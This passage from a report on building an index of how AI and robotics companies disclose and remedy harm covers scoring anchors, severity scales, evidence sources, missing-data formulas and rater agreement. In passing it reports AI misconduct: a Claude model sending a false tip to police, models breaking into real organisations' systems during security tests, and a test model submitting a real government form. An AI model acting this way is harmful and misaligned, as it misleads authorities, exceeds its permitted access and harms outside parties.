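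- A rater who starts the clock when the model sent the tip would count 81 days until the police heard of it. That isn't prompt, so the score is 1.
- A rater who starts the clock when Anthropic discovered the tip would count nine days. Since the company also published an account, the score is 3.
- A rater who goes by the order of the announcements would see that the police went public first, and might give a 0.

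The last reading is perverse, since the police knew about the tip only because Anthropic had told them. The other two are reasonable. The police complained about the whole delay, most of which came before Anthropic knew anything had happened.

### Rewriting the anchors

These disagreements are about what the words mean, so more training for the raters wouldn't settle them. The builders have to change the words. An invented revision might look like this:

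| Score | Revised anchor |
|---|---|
| 0 | Outsiders found out about the incident before the company had told any of them |
| 1 | The company told an outsider first, but missed the deadline or left out a material fact it knew |
| 2 | By the deadline, the company had told the people affected and the relevant authorities, in writing, every material fact it knew |
| 3 | The company meets the anchor for 2 and published the date, harm and cause within 30 days of discovery |
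| 4 | The company meets the anchor for 3, and an independent outsider has examined its internal records and published a judgement on its account |

Three definitions go with the scale:

- The deadline is the one set by law. If no law applies, it is 15 days after discovery, which is the moment when anyone working for the company identifies the incident or receives a credible complaint about it.
- The material facts are the whole course of events until the product stopped, the harm, and the product's part in causing it.
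- A company has reported a fact only if it has stated it in words. Handing over video or computer logs is not enough.

Cruise now gets a 1. The definition of reporting requires more than video, even though video is better evidence than a written summary, because an official with a hundred crash reports to read relies on the summary to decide which videos to watch. If video alone counted, a company could disclose the worst fact only somewhere in hours of footage and claim that it had hidden nothing.

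The anchor also doesn't require raters to judge whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Raters can rarely observe a motive, but they can compare what a company knew with what it wrote. Cruise scores a 1 rather than a 0 because NHTSA at least knew about the crash and so could ask for the video, though some readers will feel that a company that misleads a regulator deserves a 0.

Anthropic gets a 3 for the Philadelphia tip because it told the police within 15 days of discovering the tip and published its account two days later. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* dates the notice to October 8 instead of October 7, but both dates meet the 15-day limit, so the score is the same. Where possible, index builders should set deadlines so that small disputes about dates don't change the score.

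Starting the clock at discovery lets a company avoid a poor disclosure score by never checking how its products behave. The invented index should therefore count the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the tip under prevention, which includes monitoring of products in use. An indicator there could score the number of days between an incident and its discovery, and Anthropic would do badly on it. A newspaper that reported only the disclosure score would leave out that result.

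No independent outsider appears to have examined Anthropic's records of the tip, so it falls short of a 4. The police could confirm from their own records that the tip had arrived and gone to spam, but they had to rely on the company's account of the date of discovery and the instructions it had given the model.

An earlier episode shows why the top score should require this kind of check. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company found them in August while preparing material to share with METR, an outside evaluator.

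Even with the revision, raters could disagree about whether the name of an affected organisation, such as a government agency, is a material fact. Anthropic left most of the organisations in its October report unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail about each case as a result. In one case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported a State Department spokesman's statement that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, but it isn't clear whether this was the same case. A sensible extra rule would let a company withhold a name if the affected organisation asks it to, but still require it to publish the date, harm and cause.

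These scores apply to single incidents. To score a whole company, raters need to look at every serious incident they can find and use the same rule to combine the scores. For example, the fictional Company B's score of 2 could mean that it normally gives the authorities full and timely reports of its robotaxi crashes but publishes nothing itself.

### Scales for the severity of harm

The word "serious" needs an anchor too. A false tip that went straight to a spam folder might not qualify as serious, in which case the Philadelphia incident wouldn't count towards Anthropic's score.

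MIT's AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of every case in the AI Incident Database. Its *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten come from a taxonomy by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe) and the sexual exploitation and abuse of children. One incident can have ratings in several categories. This suits an index that covers both chatbots and robots, because nobody has to decide how much physical injury is as bad as a case of severe psychological harm.

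A language model rates each incident from written reports. The developers say that its ratings match a consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other, which is encouraging only if the experts agree fairly well. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the lowest level mixes harmless incidents with poorly described ones. Because the tracker rates single incidents, it misses harm that builds up over many events, such as lost jobs.

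The Embodied AI Incident Severity Index, from a small project called Failure-First, covers robots and other machines. It rates incidents from 0 to 4 on five dimensions and adds the scores, for a maximum of 20. The anchors for physical harm are admirably concrete:

- 0: no physical harm to people or property
- 1: damage to property only
- 2: minor injury, such as a bruise
- 3: serious injury, such as a fracture or a stay in hospital
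- 4: at least one death

The other dimensions are the number of people affected, how autonomous the machine was, how well regulation covers it, and how likely the incident is to happen again. Autonomy and regulation may be worth recording, but they don't measure how badly anyone got hurt. Adding them to the total produces some odd results, as two of the project's own entries show:

| Dimension | Da Vinci surgical robot, adverse events | Delivery robots, vandalism and theft |
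|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4 | 1 |
| Scale | 4 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 3 |
| Gaps in regulation | 1 | 4 |
| Likelihood of recurrence | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |

Failure-First attributes at least 274 deaths to the first entry, while the second mostly concerns damage to the robots themselves. If only physical harm and scale counted, the surgical robot would score 8 points and the other entry 3. Across all 38 incidents, the average score was 1.9 for physical harm and 2.8 for gaps in regulation, so gaps in regulation typically add more to an incident's "severity" than physical harm does.

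A single analyst assigned all the scores, and Failure-First acknowledges that nobody has tested whether a second analyst would agree. The anchors for scale are one likely source of disagreement. "Dozens affected" scores 2 and "hundreds affected" scores 3. The entry for Tesla's driver-assistance systems cites more than 65 deaths and gets a 3, which makes sense if "affected" includes injured survivors. A rater who counted only deaths would give it a 2, and Tesla's total would drop from 15 points to 14, level with the delivery robots. Adding "killed or injured" to the anchors would make clear that injuries count.

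### Why severity and response need separate scores

A harm-accountability index should never add the severity of an incident to the quality of the company's response, because a company that covered up a minor accident could then tie with one that handled a terrible accident well. If Cruise had described the dragging in its first report, the pedestrian's injuries would have been just as bad, but its disclosure score could have been a 2 or higher. If Anthropic had told nobody about the false tip, the harm would still have been minimal, but the company would have deserved a 0 once the story came out.

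Outcome bias is another reason to score the severity of a harm separately from the company's response. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave people descriptions of medical decisions and how they had turned out. People judged the same decision more harshly when the outcome was bad, even though the doctor could not have known it in advance. Raters who have just read about a woman trapped under a car may well mark down everything the company did afterwards. An index can limit this bias by having different people score severity and response. It can't completely hide the harm from those scoring the response, because they need to know what happened to judge whether the company's account was complete.

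The index can still use severity without adding or subtracting points for it. Severity can determine which incidents count as serious and, as in the European code, set the deadline for reporting them. With limits like the code's, a company whose robot had killed someone would have 10 days to report it, while one whose robot had broken a wrist might have 15.

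## Gathering evidence and scoring silence

To apply the anchors for incident disclosure, a rater has to know when a company learned of an incident, what it knew and whom it told. Only the company has all of those facts, so the rater has to rely on other people's records and what the company chooses to publish. For many indicators the rater finds no evidence, so index builders also need a rule for scoring missing evidence.

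### What each source can prove

The table runs roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Source | Who controls it | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Court and regulator records | Judges, officials and the parties to a case | Leaves out people who never sue or complain |
| Independent tests | The testers, though companies may control access | Misses harm outside the test, so products look safer |
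| Company documents | The company | Favours the company |
| Company survey answers | The company | Favours the company, which also decides whether to reply |
| Journalism | Reporters, editors and their sources | Makes famous companies look worse than obscure ones |
| Incident databases | Researchers and volunteers, working mostly from news reports | Repeats the errors of journalism and adds labelling mistakes |

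A judgment or a regulator's order ranks first as evidence because the company had a chance to dispute the facts. These records are especially useful for scoring remedy and correction. For example, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved its $650 million settlement of an Illinois privacy case. A new lawsuit is much weaker evidence because it contains only one side's allegations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that the number of lawsuits reflects the legal market's response to AI as well as the underlying harm.

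Regulators also hold evidence that an index can't use. Saeri and colleagues point out that California receives reports of critical safety incidents from frontier developers but does not publish them.

Independent tests are harder for a company to shape than its own documents, but they mostly measure the product. The Future of Life Institute recommends treating the results of its safety benchmarks as a floor, because they miss much real harm, such as users' self-harm. Testers may also depend on the company they test. In 2026 the institute began asking companies what financial, governance and commercial ties they have with their outside evaluators. No benchmark shows whether a company compensates the people it hurts, though the people scoring it could learn something by sending test complaints and timing the replies.

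The best company documents to use as evidence are those that expose the company to a penalty for lying. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in public filings and may be liable for misstatements. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well these filings cover harm from AI. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and found 1,901 in which a company involved had filed both before and after the event. In half of those, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

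Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as a chatbot giving false information, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. A company has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so harm to outsiders tends to appear only when it might cost the company money.

A filing that mentions the relevant risk may still reveal very little. In their filings, companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. In 88 percent of cases where a company had already disclosed the type of risk, it left the passage unchanged after the incident or edited it without adding anything about that risk. An index should not give a company credit for incident disclosure if it has only warned investors that its products might cause harm.

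Survey answers fill gaps in published documents. Sixteen of the institute's survey questions concern whistleblowing policies, which many companies don't publish in full. Outsiders can't check most of the answers, so raters should trust unflattering ones more, such as OpenAI's answer about incident reporting.

The institute credits journalists with exposing practices that companies had not disclosed, but journalists don't cover all companies equally. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database, which depends on their work, over-represents cases that grab attention or fit a current debate. One entry can also combine several separate harms that the press had presented as a single story.

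The databases' labels need checking as well. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database listed both Meta and hackers as "deployers" of a Meta AI system that the hackers had exploited. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) cites the database only to verify particular incidents, not to show how common they are. An index should use it similarly, to find cases and then look for stronger evidence about each one.

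In Mushkani's AI Pluralism Index, a company gets full credit only if a public document shows who makes the decisions, how the process works and what came of it. Press releases without these details don't count, nor do private assurances to the index's team, and secondary reporting alone earns no credit. This rule is sensible for awarding points, but a harm-accountability index needs a different one for deducting them, because companies rarely publish documents about their own cover-ups. Court findings and well-sourced journalism should be enough to lower a score.

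### Why incident counts mislead

As with robot accidents, ranking companies by their number of entries in an incident database would penalise those with the most users. Calculating rates instead would require usage figures, which are mostly missing. According to Wan and colleagues, none of the 13 developers in the 2025 Transparency Index published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

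*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes dividing by "exposure proxies", rough substitutes for the amount of use. Its model also corrects for the delay between an incident and its report, and uses Google search trends to help separate a real increase in risk from a burst of public attention. These corrections seem better suited to tracking a type of product over time than to ranking individual companies.

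Press attention distorts the count further. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry:

- The harm has to be detectable.
- Someone has to recognise it as a failure of AI.
- Someone has to make a record that survives.
- The record has to reach a person who reports it.
- The database has to pick up the report.
- The report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

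Biases at each filter multiply. Suppose incidents at a famous company have a 90 percent chance of passing each of the six filters, while those at an obscure company have a 70 percent chance. Then 53 percent of the famous company's incidents reach the database (0.9⁶), but 12 percent of the obscure company's do (0.7⁶). If both companies had caused the same number of incidents, the famous one would have more than four times as many entries.

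Some kinds of harm hardly appear in incident records. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes that dependence on a chatbot, for instance, builds up slowly and rarely produces a single event to report. A companion app could therefore harm many people and still have few recorded incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that the press may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine, which makes comparisons over time unreliable too.

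Raw counts also penalise companies for self-reporting. The public knows about several of Anthropic's incidents only because the company searched its own transcripts and published what it found. A competitor that never searched would have a cleaner record. Mushkani does not penalise companies for incidents they disclose, and gives them credit for those that come with a proper post-mortem.

The Pluralism Index goes further and converts counts, including the number of disclosed incidents, into points:

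s(c) = min(1, log(1 + c) / log(1 + c_ref))

Here c is the company's count and c_ref is the 95th percentile among the companies scored. Because of the logarithm, each extra incident adds less to the score than the one before. If c_ref were 20, four disclosed incidents would earn 0.53 of a point and 20 would earn the full point. This limits the reward for disclosing trivial incidents, but a company with more accidents also has more to disclose, so it could outscore a safer and equally honest competitor.

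A better measure would be the share of a company's known serious incidents that it disclosed before anyone else did. A company that disclosed two out of two would then tie with one that disclosed 20 out of 20. Like any measure that relies on public evidence, this one can't detect incidents that a company has kept hidden.

### Three scores for missing evidence

Most indexes convert a failed search into a zero. Mushkani instead calculates three scores, each making a different assumption about the indicators for which raters found no evidence. Let n be the number of indicators, k the number with evidence, and T the sum of the known scores, each between 0 and 1. Then:

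Evidence score (unknown counts as zero) = T / n

Known-only score (unknown left out) = T / k

Optimistic score (unknown counts as full marks) = (T + n − k) / n

Coverage = k / n

The Pluralism Index applies these formulas within each of its four "pillars", such as transparency and accountability, and then averages the four results.

Suppose raters assess a company on five equally weighted indicators and find evidence for two, which they score 0.75 and 0.5. T is 1.25, so the same two ratings give an evidence score of 1.25 / 5 = 0.25, a known-only score of 1.25 / 2 = 0.625 and an optimistic score of (1.25 + 3) / 5 = 0.85. Coverage is 2 / 5, or 40 percent.

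Now suppose the company takes down the document that earned the 0.5:

| Invented company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence score | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Known-only score | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Optimistic score | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Coverage | 40% | 20% |

The company's known-only and optimistic scores both rise just because it hid something. The evidence score is the only one that never rewards a company for withholding information. Mushkani recommends that buyers of AI use the evidence score along with minimum levels of coverage, and that researchers use the known-only score if they report it with the full range.

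The evidence score has the opposite weakness, disclosure bias. All three scores rely on the evidence raters found being accurate, so the evidence score isn't a true minimum either. Mushkani acknowledges that a company could game the index by documenting practices it doesn't follow.

The gap between the optimistic and evidence scores is (n − k) / n, or 1 minus the coverage. In the pilot, coverage ranged from roughly 15 to 40 percent, with a median near 18 percent, so the gap for a typical company was about four fifths of the scale.

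Ranges that wide make it almost impossible to rank companies. In the pilot, OpenAI had the highest known-only score, 0.32 with about 40 percent coverage, and Anthropic came second with 0.20 and about 28 percent. If coverage was similar across the four pillars, OpenAI's range runs from about 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from about 0.06 to 0.78, so either company could be far ahead of the other.

The range shows how much of a ranking comes from evidence and how much from the treatment of gaps. The extremes are unlikely, since few people would believe that a company deserved full marks on every question it hadn't answered.

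The same problem affects the invented Company A, the AI lab that scored 0 for remedy and 70 out of 100 overall. That 0 needs evidence, such as terms of service that rule out any claim. If raters had found nothing about remedy, Company A's total could be anywhere from 70 to 95. Leaving remedy out would give it 93, near the top of that range, and so reward it for disclosing nothing.

### What silence means

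The choice between these treatments depends on why companies are usually silent. A company may not mention a risk because it doesn't face that risk, manages it privately, or hasn't thought about it.

In an October 2026 study of 200 large companies, Saeri and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech checked 539 company documents for 24 AI risks and compared the results with the judgements of 272 experts. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged none of the risks.

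Companies more exposed to a risk were only modestly more likely to acknowledge it, so silence was weak evidence that the risk didn't apply. Among the largest 100 companies, each extra point of vulnerability on a five-point scale raised the chance that a company acknowledged a risk by 7.4 percentage points. Companies in sectors that experts rated extremely vulnerable to a risk still failed to acknowledge it 77 percent of the time.

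Companies that the experts considered most responsible for a risk, based on their role in the industry, did not appear more likely than other companies to acknowledge it. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, which is AI acting against human goals or values. The count for misalignment may be too low because the researchers excluded model cards, the documents where developers describe individual models and might well discuss misalignment.

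A company that doesn't mention risks may still be acting on them. In the same group of 100, 71 companies reported taking some measure against AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three reported precautions without naming a risk.

Allmendinger and colleagues' data allow a more direct test, because they start from harm that had already happened. Amazon's filings had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple's before 12 of 72. In the other cases, silence did not mean that nothing had gone wrong. The companies may have stayed silent because a single incident is too small to matter to investors in such large companies.

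Silence is therefore generally a poor guide to conduct, but it is more informative for some indicators than for others. An injured person can't use a claims process that nobody can find, so an index can fairly give a score of zero when raters can't find one. Silence is weak evidence about whether engineers found the root cause of a fault, so the rater should record that answer as unknown.

Raters should also record refusals separately from blanks, so that readers can judge any reasons a company gives. In the Transparency Index, Google acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the information for 30 of the 100 indicators and gave reasons for some of them, such as protecting trade secrets.

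Asking companies to fill the gaps is of limited help. Saeri and colleagues' emails inviting corrections and missing documents reached 173 companies, and 16 replied.

### Companies that write their own reports

Scores in the 2025 Transparency Index depended heavily on who prepared the evidence. The six reports that Wan and colleagues wrote from public sources scored, on average, about half as much as the seven that companies wrote themselves.

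One explanation is that companies used their reports to publish facts that no outsider could have found. The differences between topics support this. On 59 percent of the indicators about the resources behind a model, only companies that had written their own reports scored any points. The same was true of 17 percent of the indicators about the model itself and 22 percent of those about what happens after release.

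But secretive companies may also be less willing to write a report. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on public items, such as a change log or openly released model weights. A company could not gain an advantage on these by writing its own report. Companies that had written one still averaged 4.6 points out of 6, compared with 3.5 for the others. This gap is smaller than the one in the overall scores, so both explanations are probably partly right.

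Some of the advantage may come from knowing what the raters want. Wan and colleagues gave companies an example of a good answer for each indicator, and almost every answer from IBM, the top scorer, followed its format. Clear instructions helped the team get comparable facts, but companies that declined to take part didn't benefit from that guidance.

A harm-accountability index could reduce the problem by publishing two scores for each company. One would use only evidence that outsiders could find for every company, and the other would add whatever the company supplied. Readers could then see how many points came from cooperating with the index.

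### Searching with AI

Much of this work is slow reading, which AI can now do cheaply. For the six companies that didn't write reports, Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own search and compared the results. On average, the agent missed information that the team had found on 8 indicators per company, but found additional information on 13. It did better than the team for five of the six companies and tied with it on Alibaba.

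People did better on the resources behind a model, where the answer was usually deep in one or two technical documents, while the agent did better on what happens after release, where the facts were scattered across many pages. Evidence on harm accountability is probably more like the post-release evidence, since it is spread across court dockets, recall notices, terms of service and local news.

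The agent could not replace the people, however. The human searchers' errors were mostly omissions, while the agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and often only an expert could tell. The agent ran on Claude 4, a 2025 model, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

Saeri and colleagues used AI more cautiously. They searched company websites by keyword and looked for annual reports manually, then ran a supplementary search with AI agents, which contributed 82 of the 539 documents. Another model sorted nearly 14,000 search results, but a person made every final choice because the model agreed with human decisions only 80 percent of the time in a test of 86 results. The software for extracting passages handled only English, so a fluent reader went through seven Chinese documents by hand.

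AI has done better at classifying evidence that people have already found. Saeri and colleagues' model agreed with human coders more closely than the coders agreed with each other on whether a passage acknowledged any risk. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and the coders, and from 0.43 to 0.72 among the coders. Allmendinger and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.92 between the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and a human coder on 100 incidents.

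These results support using AI for a first pass, with people checking any finding that would change a score. Wan and colleagues' agent also had a conflict of interest, because it was based on Claude, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, was one of the six companies it investigated. They reviewed the agent's findings themselves and report no sign of favouritism, but an index that ranks AI companies would be safer running each search with models from at least two competing companies.

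## Rating companies and measuring agreement

Raters compare the collected evidence with the anchors and choose a score for each indicator. If a second rater would choose a different score from the same evidence, the score depends partly on who did the rating. Reliability is the extent to which different raters, or the same rater on two occasions, give the same score on the same evidence. A reliable score can still be wrong, since two raters can make the same mistake, but readers can't learn much about a company from an unreliable score.

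### Score first, discuss later

The builders first train the raters, then have them score independently. They save every rater's scores and calculate how often the raters agreed before letting them discuss their differences. If raters talk before writing down their scores, one may defer to the other, and their agreement no longer shows that the anchors are clear.

In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026) did much of this when they rated 89 AI models that analyse satellite images. Two raters first rated the same 20 models and agreed on 93.0 percent of 244 ratings. They disagreed mainly about the boundary between 2 and 3 on the scale for ease of access. When a model came with both a list of required software and a demonstration notebook, one rater always gave it a 3, while the other sometimes gave it a 2. The raters clarified this boundary,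 then divided the other 69 models between them.

Dividing the 69 models between two raters saved time, but only one person scored each model, and a stricter rater would have held half of them to a higher standard. An index of ten or twenty companies is small enough for two people to score every company. If the raters have to split the work, they should split it by indicator, so that a strict rater is equally strict with every company.

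For the 2023 Transparency Index, two researchers scored each company on each indicator and recorded a source and a written reason for each score. Bommasani and colleagues report that disagreements usually arose because one researcher had missed something or because the two had interpreted the indicator differently. Raters can easily fix the first problem by discussing it. When they interpret an indicator differently, they need to write a clearer anchor and then rescore every company on that indicator, not just the one they disagreed about.

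### Agreement beyond chance

The two researchers gave the same score in 85.2 percent of 1,000 judgements. They would have agreed fairly often even by guessing, because the only possible scores were 0 and 1. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.67. Rearranging the formula gives the chance rate:

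p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.852 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) = 0.55

So the researchers would have agreed about 55 percent of the time by chance, and their actual agreement was two thirds of the way from there to perfect agreement. The 55 percent figure is plausible because companies averaged 37 points out of 100, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 53 percent of the time (0.37² + 0.63²).

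The team repeated the exercise in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) and again in the 2025 edition (Wan and colleagues), which had the highest agreement so far.

| Edition | Judgements | Disagreements | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | about 0.7 (estimate) |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | about 0.75 (estimate) |

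The two estimates assume that each rater awarded points about half the time in 2024 and 31 percent of the time in 2025. The 31 percent figure was the average before companies responded to their draft scores.

Even good agreement on single indicators leaves some doubt about the totals. In 2023 the two researchers disagreed on about 15 indicators per company. If each researcher was equally likely to give the higher score on those indicators, their totals for a company would typically have differed by about four points (√14.8 = 3.8), while Stability AI finished only one point behind OpenAI that year. Discussion probably removed much of the error, but measuring how much would require a second pair of raters to repeat the whole process.

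Companies' objections provide a partial check on the scores. In 2023, eight companies contested about 70 scores between them and gained about 10 points net. This suggests the agreed scores were mostly sound, although a company has no reason to report a point it didn't deserve.

The raters were on the team that wrote the indicators, so they probably agreed more than outsiders would have. In the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that future editions might use scorers from outside the team. Some indexes have no second rater. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) scores 14 companies on their use of AI. One of its design principles is that any analyst using the same data should get within half a point of the published industry scores, but Barr concedes that agreement between raters is "not yet established".

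### Scales with more than two points

If two raters give a company 3 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, ordinary kappa counts that as just as much disagreement as 0 and 4. Three other statistics account for the size of the disagreement.

Weighted kappa compares two raters and counts bigger gaps as worse:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij)

O_ij is the share of cases in which the first rater chose score i and the second chose j, E_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty, often the squared gap (i − j)².

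Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some items, by comparing the observed disagreement D_o with the disagreement expected by chance D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the companies, and not from differences between raters or from random error:

ICC = V_companies / (V_companies + V_raters + V_error)

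By common rules of thumb, an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions, and an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

All these statistics are unstable in small samples. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty methods of governing AI on a four-point readiness scale, and a second rater rescored seven of them. The two agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, which by convention is "moderate", and 0.74 with squared weights, which is "substantial". Ansari had chosen the weighted version in advance, which ruled out picking the higher figure afterwards, but warns against reading too much into it. One more disagreement would have lowered the unweighted figure to about 0.3, and one fewer would have raised it to nearly 0.8.

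A rough formula shows how many judgements two people need to score:

standard error of κ ≈ √(p_o(1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e)

For the 1,000 judgements in the 2023 Transparency Index, the standard error of kappa is about 0.025, so the 95 percent interval around 0.67 runs from 0.62 to 0.72. For Ansari's seven items, the standard error is about 0.28, so the interval is wide enough to include almost any result. At the 2023 levels of agreement, estimating an index's kappa to within 0.1 would take about 240 judgements. More would be safer, because the formula treats every judgement as independent, and judgements about the same company may not be.

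### When nearly every score is the same

Kappa can also be close to zero when raters rarely disagree. Suppose two raters look for a working claims process at 100 companies. Both find none at 94. The first rater alone finds one at three companies, and the second alone finds one at three others. They agree 94 percent of the time. Each says "no" 97 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03² = 94.2 percent, and kappa is about −0.03.

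This is a realistic problem for indicators on remedy, because none of the ten developers in the 2023 Transparency Index had a mechanism for redress. Young and colleagues had a similar problem with features that almost all models had or almost all lacked, so they reported Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement, p_e, differently. For yes-or-no scores, p_e is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "yes" answers. In the example, p_e is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.058, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058) = 0.94.

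Young and colleagues consider AC1 the better guide to true agreement in such cases. But the low kappa is still a reason for caution here, because the raters never agreed that a company had a claims process. An index's builders should publish the counts along with both statistics. They could also add some companies from other industries with well-run claims processes to the training set, to check that raters can recognise such a process.

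### Experts can disagree too

Expert raters don't necessarily agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm. They had detailed descriptions of the scores and had practised together for 90 minutes.

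The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality being rated, so all eight results were poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies concerning suicide and self-harm, where mistakes could be most dangerous, than about those concerning attention deficit disorder.

Agreement was lowest on whether a reply was clear about the chatbot's limits, with an alpha of −0.20. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a more lenient colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

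Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had different clinical philosophies and that better measurement would not resolve their disagreement. Better measurement probably can't settle which standard is better, but both psychiatrists could surely have agreed on whether a reply said it came from an AI. The builders of an index can choose one standard, write it into the anchor and defend the choice publicly. Raters should then agree on the score even if some dislike the standard.

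The low correlations may also exaggerate the problem somewhat. If most of the replies were about equally good, even modest disagreement among the psychiatrists would produce a low ICC. Companies' responses to accidents probably vary more in quality than those replies did.

### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency to let a general impression influence every separate score. A rater who admires a company's safety research may score its claims process too leniently.

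Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, found signs of this at a global bank. After watching vendors' demonstrations, a panel scored ten platforms for building AI agents from 1 to 10 on each of nine qualities. Cronbach's alpha across the nine qualities was 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and eight of the nine correlated with the total at 0.93 or higher. Two of the qualities, memory and support for open standards, have little to do with each other, so their scores should not have risen and fallen together so closely. Ali and colleagues estimate that the panel measured about one and a half separate qualities instead of nine.

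Alternatively, the better vendors may really have been better at nearly everything. The bank's results can't show which explanation is right, because the same people scored all nine qualities. The bank didn't keep the individual raters' scores, so Ali and colleagues could not calculate agreement. Even high agreement would not have ruled out a halo effect, since a slick demonstration can impress a whole panel.

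They propose requiring specific evidence for each quality and scoring the qualities in separate sessions or with separate groups of specialists. A harm-accountability index could have one pair of raters score remedy for every company without seeing the evidence on prevention. If a rater impressed by the invented Company A's prevention work generously gave it a 1 for remedy instead of a 0, its total would rise from 70 to 76 out of 100.

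### A panel with confidential grades

The Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers could easily have applied different standards or been influenced by a halo effect, but outsiders can't check because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

It is still possible to estimate how much the reviewers' disagreements might matter. Suppose that their overall scores for a company have a standard deviation of 0.7 grade points, the distance between a C and a B-. The standard error of the average is then:

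0.7 / √7 = 0.26

Z.ai scored 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud. The spread of 0.7 is an assumption, but even an implausibly small spread of 0.1 would give a standard error of 0.04, so the gap is no real evidence that Z.ai did better.

Larger gaps, such as Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI, are harder to judge. A reviewer who is strict with both companies lowers both scores without changing the gap, so the reliability of the lead depends on how much the reviewers differed about the gap itself. The published averages are consistent with all seven reviewers putting Anthropic ahead by 0.2 to 0.5 points, which would make its lead solid, but also with three of them preferring OpenAI, which would not.

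Some comparisons are weaker still because not every reviewer graded every domain. If only three people graded a domain, the same spread would give a standard error of 0.40. Existential Safety might be the weakest domain partly because stricter reviewers graded it, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since six of the nine companies received failing grades in it.

Changes in the panel can also affect trends. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in the summer of 2026, missing a C+ by 0.02 points. One reviewer, Robert Trager of Oxford University, was new to the panel. In an average of seven grades, one reviewer grading 0.14 points lower reduces the result by 0.02. There is no evidence that the change in reviewers caused the drop, but readers can't rule it out.

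The institute gives its reviewers this much freedom so that they can emphasise what they consider most critical. This is reasonable, because raters can agree perfectly on whether a company has published a policy and still miss that its managers ignore it. An expert who has studied many such policies may notice. The institute acknowledges an "inherent tension" between this discretion and consistency across reviewers and domains.

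An index could limit experts' discretion and still keep most of its benefit. Raters would first score every indicator against its anchors. An expert could then move a subdimension's score by up to one point, and the index would publish the reason and both scores.

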